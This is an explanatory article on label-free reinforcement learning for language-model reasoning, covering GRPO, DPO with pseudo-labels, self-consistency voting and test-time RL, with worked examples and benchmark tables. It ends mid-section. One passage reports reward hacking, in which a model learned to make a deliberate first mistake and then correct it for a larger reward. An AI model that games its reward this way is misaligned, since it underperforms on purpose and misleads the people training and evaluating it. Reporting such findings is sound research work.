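# Label-free reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models: replacing human-labelled answers with pseudo-feedback, consistency and self-play

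## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what does "label-free" remove?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a rule or program checks each final answer against a label, which is a known correct answer from outside the model, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Label-free reinforcement learning keeps most of this procedure but replaces the labels with another signal, such as agreement among the model's own answers, its confidence, or the result from a proof checker.

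The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. Until then, most reinforcement learning on language models had used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether a response is correct. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format. The model's average accuracy on a hard school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody wrote out reasoning for the model to copy, but the training still needed a correct answer for every problem.

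### One pass through the loop

A training set might contain the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The correct answer, 24, is stored next to the question and is called the label.

The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over possible responses. The policy writes several complete responses to the question, often eight, which are called rollouts. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. Suppose three of the eight end in 24, two end in 6 (from multiplying the exponents in 2³·3²·5 without first adding one to each), and the other three end in 12, 23 and 36.

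A program has to find the final answer inside each response. Guo and colleagues prompted the model to give its reasoning first and then its answer between tags, so that the program could locate the answer. A response can score zero if the correct answer is outside the tags.

A checker then tests the answer. For mathematics, it usually tests whether two expressions are equivalent, because comparing strings would treat 8/5 and 1.6 as different answers. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The correctness reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer of 24 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with a clean derivation.

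The supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper describes a labelled dataset of 26,000 mathematics problems with reference answers, 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

### From rewards to an update

Most of the work on label-free rewards turns rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If a group of $G$ rollouts has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

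$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the divisor example, three rewards are 1 and five are 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484, about −0.77. The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and includes a small constant to prevent division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. In such a group every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem.

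When a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the formula reduces to $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. In a group of eight, a single correct rollout gets +2.65 and a single wrong one gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

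The update then adjusts the model's parameters. Every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and the update makes the token more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two brakes limit the change. GRPO computes the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that sampled it, and maximizes

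$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout brings no further benefit once that probability has grown by a fifth. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of the model, also limits how much the policy changes. Some researchers make this penalty tiny or drop it.

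An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the same clipping but estimates its baseline with a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, which saves the memory a value model would need.

GRPO uses the label only to compute the reward $r_i$. The later steps work on any numbers they receive, so eight random rewards would still produce eight normalized advantages. Normalization also removes the size of the differences between rewards. If four rollouts score 0.51 and four score 0.49, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong. Replacing the label is therefore easy to implement, but GRPO cannot detect when the replacement fails to track correctness.

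### How researchers score the result

The usual measures give different results on the same eight answers. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sample, here 3/8 or 37.5%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If we draw two of these eight rollouts at random, the chance that both are wrong is 10/28, so pass@2 is about 64%. Pass@8 is 100%. Maj@n scores the most common answer among n samples. Here that is 24, the correct answer, so maj@8 is 100% on this problem. If all five wrong rollouts had agreed on 6, maj@8 would have been zero, while pass@1 and pass@8 would have stayed the same.

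A model can raise its pass@1 without raising its pass@k for large k, by more reliably producing answers it already found occasionally. Pass@k also means little on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives at least one correct answer in sixteen tries 99% of the time.

A handful of benchmarks recur:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has thirty problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
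- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions, is the easier contest from which students qualify for AIME.
- MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming problems by date, so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data.

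AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one or two answers can noticeably change a score. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, took one answer per problem and report 26.7% for one reward and 33.3% for another, a difference of two problems. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, average over 32 sampled answers per problem (avg@32), which gives a much steadier estimate of pass@1, though still over very few problems.

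Most of the experiments use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or Llama, from Meta, two families of models with downloadable weights. Many of the models have between one and eight billion parameters, so their scores are useful for comparing rewards but are little guide to how the strongest AI systems would perform. The choice of family can also affect the results. Xin and colleagues observe that Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialized in mathematics, has high pass@64 but weak pass@1, meaning that it usually finds a right answer within 64 tries but often not on the first. Such a model can improve a lot just by becoming more consistent. He and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on the same label-free reward and got strikingly different results, so a success on Qwen alone is weak evidence that a method works in general.

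### Why do without labels?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that automatic checking does not remove the cost of labels, because every new problem still needs its own answer or tests. Writing tests can take a lot of work. When the DeepSeek-R1 team gathered 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites, the sites' original tests were not public, so the team had a language model write candidate tests. They used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

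The cost of labelled answers is a minor obstacle for school and contest mathematics, where a well-funded laboratory can collect tens of thousands of problems that come with answers. It is a larger obstacle in specialist fields, where an expert has to work out each answer.

The other argument concerns future models. He and colleagues write that as models reach or surpass human expertise in specialized domains, reliable answers become harder to obtain at any price. A method that needs those answers would then stall in the domains where it would be most useful.

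This second argument is the more important one, and the usual experiments hardly test it. He and colleagues, for example, train mostly on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with answers. They withhold the answers from the reward and use them to monitor the training. Researchers need answers to measure accuracy, but this means that the evidence comes from problems people can already solve. Applying it to problems nobody can solve requires an extra assumption.

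### The answer, the checker and the problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a problem, a reference answer and a checker that compares the model's answer with the reference. "Without supervision" can mean that any of these is missing, and which one is missing makes a large difference.

A method called VeriFree drops the checker and keeps the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, designed it for fields such as law, chemistry and business, where no simple rule can decide whether two answers mean the same thing. One could ask a second language model to compare them, but that takes memory, and the policy may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. VeriFree has the policy write only its reasoning $z$ for the question $x$. It then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and takes as the reward the probability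 that the policy assigns to that answer:

$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Suppose that, after a given chain of reasoning, the policy would produce the correct answer, 24, with probability 0.7. Ordinary RLVR samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.7 every time. The expected reward is the same, but it no longer depends on which answer is sampled, which is why Zhou and colleagues can prove that the variance of the gradient estimate never increases. The equivalence holds only if exactly one string counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5, for example, VeriFree gives no direct credit for 1.6. In practice this did little harm. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a model checking the answers.

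However, VeriFree is not label-free, because someone must still supply the answer $y^*$ for every problem. Yang and colleagues group it with rewards "beyond human evaluation" because no person or trained judge scores the new rollouts, but they add that writing a separate answer for every task is still close to ordinary supervision.

Other tasks can be checked without a labelled answer. Finding the antiderivative of a function can be hard, for example, but a proposed one can be tested by numerical evaluation at sample points. A majority vote among rollouts removes both the label and any independent test of correctness, leaving only a rule for deciding when two answers match. In self-play, the model also writes the problems. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish where the reward comes from and where the tasks come from. A method can need no human input for one while depending heavily on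 it for the other.

### Intrinsic and external rewards

He et al. call the field unsupervised RLVR and sort its rewards by origin. An intrinsic reward comes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. It may measure how confident the model is in a single response, or how well a response agrees with other samples. An external reward comes from something outside the model, such as a compiler, a proof checker, a puzzle's rules or existing text in which the next words are known.

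He and colleagues make this distinction because, they argue, an intrinsic reward can only bring out what the model already knows, whereas a compiler checks sophisticated programs as reliably as simple ones. This is true of compilers, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests miss the case where it fails.

Some methods are hard to classify this way. He and colleagues' main example of an external reward uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then, under a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. They count this as external because checking an expression is far easier than finding one. But the same model does the checking, so if it is bad at arithmetic, its verdicts will be bad too. The two surveys also classify DeepSeekMath-V2 differently. This system writes proofs and has a trained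 verifier assess them. He and colleagues list it among external label-free methods, while Yang and colleagues put it with evaluators grounded in human criteria.

In a related line of work, general self-rewarding, a model judges its own responses to open-ended requests, where no single answer is correct. In one well-known version, the model writes several responses, scores them, and trains on pairs of the best and worst. He et al. exclude this work from their definition because the tasks have no verifiable answer. Yang et al. treat it as a boundary case because many such systems start from a model trained on human examples and judge in a format that people designed, so human standards still shape the scores even when no person reads the responses.

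## How can pseudo-feedback replace labelled preference pairs?

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same problem, with one marked as better. If a mathematics problem has a labelled answer, one can make a pair by sampling several responses and matching one that reaches that answer with one that does not. In late 2024 two research groups showed that a model's own outputs can be used instead of the label to choose the better response. Both trained on their pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only the order of the two responses, not a reward score.

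### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method for human judgments. The usual procedure at the time was to fit a reward model to those judgments and then run reinforcement learning against it, with a KL penalty. DPO pursues the same objective with a single loss. Its building block is a scaled log ratio, which compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model:

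$$h_\theta(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

For $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is any response to it, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. Each $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a whole response, the product of its token probabilities. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

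The derivation starts from a known solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the KL penalty is

$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But in the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, so $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

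Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is largest when the policy currently ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. This is sensible when the pair is ordered correctly, but if the order is wrong, a policy that ranks the two responses correctly gets an especially large update in the wrong direction.

### Turning a model's outputs into tests

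The loss does not require a person to have chosen $y_w$. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat every source of correctness as a set of test cases, each an input with an expected output. A mathematics problem has one test case, with an empty input and the final answer as its expected output. If the answer is unknown, they use either an answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, or the most common answer among the policy's own samples.

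Voting is harder to apply to code because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so Jiao and colleagues vote on the programs' outputs instead. They prompt a language model for about ten inputs to each problem, sample several programs from the policy, and run every program on every input. They treat the most common output for each input as the expected output. If seven of ten programs return 12 on some input, 12 becomes the pseudo-label for that input, whether or not it is correct.

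A program's score $r$ is the share of these tests it passes. Since some tests will be wrong, requiring a perfect score could leave a problem with no acceptable program. Two programs therefore form a pair if the better one passes at least a share $\epsilon$ of the tests and outscores the other by more than $\delta$. The paper's code experiments use $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.4$, so a program that passes eight of ten tests can pair with one that passes three, but not with one that passes five.

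They also build pairs from partial solutions. The policy completes each partial solution several times, and the share of completions that pass is its score. With GPT-4o's answers as feedback, training on pairs of full solutions brought Mathstral-7B, an open mathematics model, to 63.0% on the MATH test set, while training on pairs of partial solutions brought it to 66.7%.

In the headline result, Mathstral-7B rose from 58.3% to 68.6% on MATH, mostly because of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions raised accuracy to 61.4%, preference training on its answers raised it to 66.7%, and two rounds of self-consistency, which uses the policy's own majority answers as labels, added the last 1.9 points. A better measure of self-consistency is a run that applied it straight after fine-tuning, where one round raised accuracy from 61.4% to 64.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.8 points, from 55.0% to 57.8%,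 over five self-consistency rounds, each with a fresh batch of problems.

The code results are more surprising. Jiao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on APPS, a collection of programming problems with human-supplied tests, and compared those tests with the ones the model had helped to make:

| Training of DeepSeek-Coder-7B | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4% | 22.9% |
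| Then pairs from the true tests | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Then pairs from self-made tests | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| Same, with fewer self-made tests | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Self-made tests, two further rounds with added problems | 19.1% | 24.3% |

The generated tests did slightly better than the human ones from APPS, even though their pseudo-labels matched the outputs of a known correct program only 62.7% of the time. This is probably because there were about ten generated tests per training problem and only about five human ones, so the generated sets could catch more faulty programs. When the researchers cut the generated tests down to the number of human ones, performance fell below that of the fine-tuned model, so the human tests were clearly better individually.

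The model also relied on human-supplied tests before this stage, because it was fine-tuned on GPT-4o programs that had passed the true APPS tests. GPT-4o and Mistral Large generated the inputs for the self-made tests, and the policy supplied the expected outputs, which is the hard part. Later work uses generated unit tests in online reinforcement learning.

### The most common answer against the least common

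*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO; Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule. The model answers a problem $k$ times, and each response gets one vote for every response with the same final answer. A response with the most votes becomes the chosen one, $y^+$, and a response with the fewest becomes the rejected one, $y^-$. The idea is that a model's wrong answers seldom agree with each other.

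Votes also measure how far to trust the pair. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for response $y$, the pair's weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k},$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-w(x)\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\frac{\alpha\,w(x)}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight, with $\pi_t$, the model from the start of the round, as the reference. The second term trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, where $|y^+|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets how much the imitation counts. Imitation helps because DPO depends only on the gap between the two responses, which can widen even as both become less likely.

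The correct answer to the earlier question about the divisors of 360 is 24. Suppose that five of eight responses end in 24, two in 6 and one in 12. The method picks one of the five at random as $y^+$ and takes the response ending in 12 as $y^-$, so the weight is $(5-1)/8=0.5$. At the first update the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the DPO part of the loss is $0.5\times\log 2\approx 0.35$. Suppose training then raises the log probability of $y^+$ by 0.4 and lowers that of $y^-$ by 0.6. With $\beta=0.5$, the value Prasad and colleagues use, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and this part of the loss falls to about 0.24.

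If five responses had ended in 6 and only one in 24, the weight would still have been 0.5 and the policy would have learned to avoid the right answer. A vote threshold is meant to exclude weak majorities, which are more often wrong. In the first round on mathematics, Prasad and colleagues required the leading answer to have at least half the votes. Under that rule, the earlier group of eight rollouts, in which 24 led with three votes, would have produced no pair.

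Their main experiments trained Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH. All trained models in this table had two rounds, and the scores are for a single answer without sampling:

| Source of the training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Pairs ranked by a separate reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Imitation of majority answers, without pairs | 56.7% | 17.0% |
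| ScPO without labels | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs from labelled answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| ScPO with labels plus unlabelled new problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Without labels, ScPO came within a point of training on labelled pairs. It also beat training the model to imitate the majority answers, so the rejected responses seem to provide useful information. Removing the weights lowered first-round GSM8K accuracy from 61.0% to 58.5%.

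Some of the GSM8K gain in the table may not require training, because the untrained model had to answer without any examples. When Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, ScPO raised its score from 43.1% to 64.2%. Jiao and colleagues report 56.7% for the same base model with eight worked examples in the prompt and no training. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but it looks as though a better prompt could have produced a large part of the improvement.

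Accuracy is also sensitive to the threshold. On MATH, a threshold of a tenth of the votes gave 6,700 pairs and a final accuracy of 15.4%, while half the votes gave 1,800 pairs and 17.4%. At seven tenths the pairs were the most reliable, but only about 700 remained and accuracy was 14.8%, hardly better than with no training. Prasad and colleagues used accuracy on held-out labelled problems to choose both the threshold and the best checkpoint of each run. This is a light use of labels, but without any they could easily have picked a setting that achieved almost nothing.

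The third benchmark, ZebraLogic, has 1,000 puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. ScPO raised the share of puzzles Llama-3 8B Instruct solved from 11.6% to 18.1%, ahead of Llama-3 70B at 17.2%. Because a completed grid has many cells, two wrong solutions rarely match by accident, so voting works well even when few responses agree. Most of the gain came on easy puzzles; accuracy on hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%. ScPO trained the model on the test puzzles themselves, without solutions, and on reworded versions of them, so the result gives little evidence about performance on new puzzles.

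### Pairs in rounds or rewards during training

Both methods work in rounds. The model answers all the problems, a script builds the preference pairs, and the model trains on them before answering again. GRPO instead samples new rollouts during training and scores them immediately. Later methods use a majority vote as the reward in this setup.

Preference training works less well on old samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured this effect with labelled answers so that errors in pseudo-labels could not affect the comparison. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% before training and 53.7% after DPO on a single set of samples generated before training. Refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates raised the score to 58.9%. With fresh samples at every update, DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and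 59%, so the choice of loss made little difference. By comparison, the first GSM8K round of ScPO, with 5,300 pairs, ten passes and batches of 16, could run for about 3,300 updates on the same samples.

With pseudo-labels, though, training in rounds has advantages that a test with correct labels cannot show. The pseudo-labels stay fixed during a round, so if the model starts to prefer a wrong answer, the extra votes for that answer cannot affect the labels until the next round. Rounds also leave time to discard doubtful problems. DPO can also use the vote margin as a weight. In standard GRPO, multiplying all the rewards for one problem by 0.5 would change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor.

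In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) extended ScPO by having three copies of a model read one another's reasoning and answer again before the vote. They then compared several training methods on the same majority labels. For Llama 8B on MATH, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 23.2% with imitation, 29.7% with GRPO and 46.0% with DPO. On Phi 4B, however, GRPO reached 37.4% while DPO stayed at the starting 34.6%.

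The gap on Llama is far larger than any Lanchantin and colleagues found between the two losses. Samanta and colleagues trained compressed models with responses of at most 256 tokens, which may explain part of the gap, although the gains persisted in tests without those limits. Their GRPO runs also used majority answers from before training, so the experiment compares ways of learning from a fixed vote. It doesn't show how training on pairs would compare with training on a vote that changes with the policy.

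### Self-rewarding correction still trains on labels

A model could also judge its responses directly instead of counting votes. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, train a model to solve a problem, declare its answer correct or wrong, and try again if the verdict is "wrong". No label is needed when the finished model is in use. The name makes it easy to assume that the same is true of training, but labels enter there at every stage:

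- When the model writes several verdicts on one of its answers, a checker with the correct answer keeps only a verdict that is true.
- The same checker selects the second attempts that end in the correct answer. The model then trains on these filtered examples.
- In the reinforcement learning that follows, the main reward is whether the final answer matches the label. For DPO, labels decide which response in a pair is better.

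Xiong and colleagues state that their training relies on a ground-truth reward. Prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to correct itself without further training lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.4% to 51.4%, because the model changed many right answers. After the full training with PPO, its first attempts scored 75.8% and its final answers 80.2%. Ordinary PPO without the correction step reached 79.4%, so the full method was only 0.8 points better on this benchmark, but it was about four to five points better on two harder ones.

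PPO also did better than DPO here, possibly because only 40% to 60% of problems yielded a preference pair. For the rest, the sampled responses were all correct or all incorrect.

The trained model's verdicts on its own answers suggest that dropping the labels would be risky. On MATH-500 it recognized 98.6% of its correct answers but only 47.6% of its wrong ones, so training on those verdicts would reward more than half of its mistakes. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues likewise describe earlier self-rewarding methods as ineffective for mathematics and sometimes harmful, and propose judging the reasoning process instead.

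Reward hacking occurred even with correct labels in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. They raised the reward from 1 to 1.5 when a wrong first attempt led to a right final answer. After 150 training steps, first attempts were right 18.6% of the time and final answers 77.6%. The model had learned to start with a mistake and then correct it to get the larger reward.

Work from 2026 applies the comparison to single reasoning steps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies a DPO-style loss after an incorrect step, preferring a continuation that repairs the error to one that builds on it. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on to reject weak steps as the model writes. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 5.4 to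 10.1 points and increased the amount of generated text by 21% to 40%. The add-on replaces a separate trained verifier, but it does not replace labels, because both methods still need some way to determine which steps are bad before they can learn to avoid them.

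## How can a majority vote replace the correct answer?

The preference methods of late 2024 kept a model's votes on its own answers fixed for a whole round of training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead takes a new vote each time a problem comes up in training and immediately turns the result into a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains on contest mathematics with this method, and much of the later research on voting is aimed at improving it.

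### One vote, step by step

The policy writes 64 responses to a problem, and the most common final answer, $\hat a$, becomes the pseudo-label. A response with final answer $a_i$ gets the reward

$$R_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zuo and colleagues used only 32 of the 64 responses in the GRPO update to save computation. Everything after the reward works as in ordinary RLVR. They trained on each benchmark separately, for 10 episodes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024. If an episode is one pass through the problems, training on AIME's 30 questions required sampling about 154,000 responses.

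The majority vote can be wrong. Suppose eight rollouts end in 10, 10, 10, 7, 8, 9, 5 and 12, and the correct answer is 12. The pseudo-label is still 10, because that is the most common answer.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from vote | Reward from label | Advantage from vote | Advantage from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 7, 8, 9, 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
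| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +2.65 |

Half of the rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong. The answers 7, 8, 9 and 5 are also wrong, and because they differ from 10, they correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit", and it happens more often when wrong answers are scattered. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the responses and was correct for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right.

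The untrained model solves about 13% of AIME problems, so a reward of 0 for every response would be right about 87% of the time, close to the 92% reported here, and would teach the model nothing. In the example, the four wrong rewards go to the three rollouts that answered 10 and the only correct one, which answered 12, so the update makes 10 more likely and 12 less likely. Reward accuracy alone therefore can't explain why TTRL works, and some models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

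### Large gains on Qwen, smaller ones elsewhere

Zuo and colleagues measured pass@1 with 16 responses per question, before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
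| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | – |
| Ministral-8B | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

The best-known result is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME. The same model got slightly worse on GPQA, where no model gained more than five points. One likely reason is that GPQA has four options per question, so wrong answers often coincide, and fewer of them correctly receive zero reward when the majority is wrong. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 23.8. The method also helped DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through extensive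 reasoning training, raising its AIME score from 51.7% to 69.2%.

Six of the nine final AIME scores in the table are exact multiples of one thirtieth. With 16 responses per question, that would be unlikely unless all 16 now usually agree. Training on the majority vote seems to have made these models give the same answer to a problem every time, whether or not it is right.

### What training on the test questions shows

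TTRL trains on a benchmark's questions and then measures accuracy on the same questions. Because this training doesn't use the benchmark's answers, the test is fair for someone who wants to solve a fixed batch of hard problems. It is a poor guide to how the model would do on new problems, and if the benchmark was in the model's original training data, the vote may partly be recovering memorized answers.

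Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found that it also improved on the others. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) found less transfer for Llama. They ran TTRL both on the test questions and on a separate set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 42.4% to 59.6% on MATH-500 after training on the test questions, but only to 44.6% after training on the separate set. Its GSM8K score fell from 76.1% to 71.8%. Qwen3-8B-Base kept most of its gain, rising from 61.8% to 85.7% after training on the test questions and to 78.3% after training on the separate set. Most of Llama's benefit seems to have been specific to the questions it practised on, although the two kinds of run also differ in the difficulty of the problems and the amount of practice on each.

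*TTRL* reports that a model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its initial majority vote. This is surprising because the votes supply the labels, so the initial vote's accuracy might be expected to limit the model. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeated voting, because a better policy produces more accurate votes, which give later updates better labels. Their MATH-500 runs performed almost as well as reinforcement learning on the same questions with the correct answers.

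Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems to see where such gains come from. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered about 90% of the problems its initial vote had solved, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct recovered nearly all of them. Both also solved some problems that the initial vote had got wrong, so the vote is not a strict ceiling. But most of what these models learned was to reliably give answers the initial vote could already produce.

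TTRL failed in some AIME runs because an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size kept the model from settling on consistent answers. It also worked less well on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from the harder problems.

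The starting scores suggest that some of the improvement required no new mathematical ability. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut this average to 624. Since the model did barely better on easy problems than on hard ones, it was probably failing to finish or to state its answer clearly. Fixing that would raise the score most on easy problems.

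### Partial credit for agreement

A majority vote treats the second most common answer like the rarest one. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, gives each answer credit in proportion to its support. It sorts $G$ responses into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each response with its cluster's share:

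$$r_i=\frac{|c(i)|}{G},$$

where $|c(i)|$ is the number of responses in the cluster that contains response $i$. This pushes the policy towards lower semantic entropy, $H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, which measures how widely its answers are spread over different meanings.

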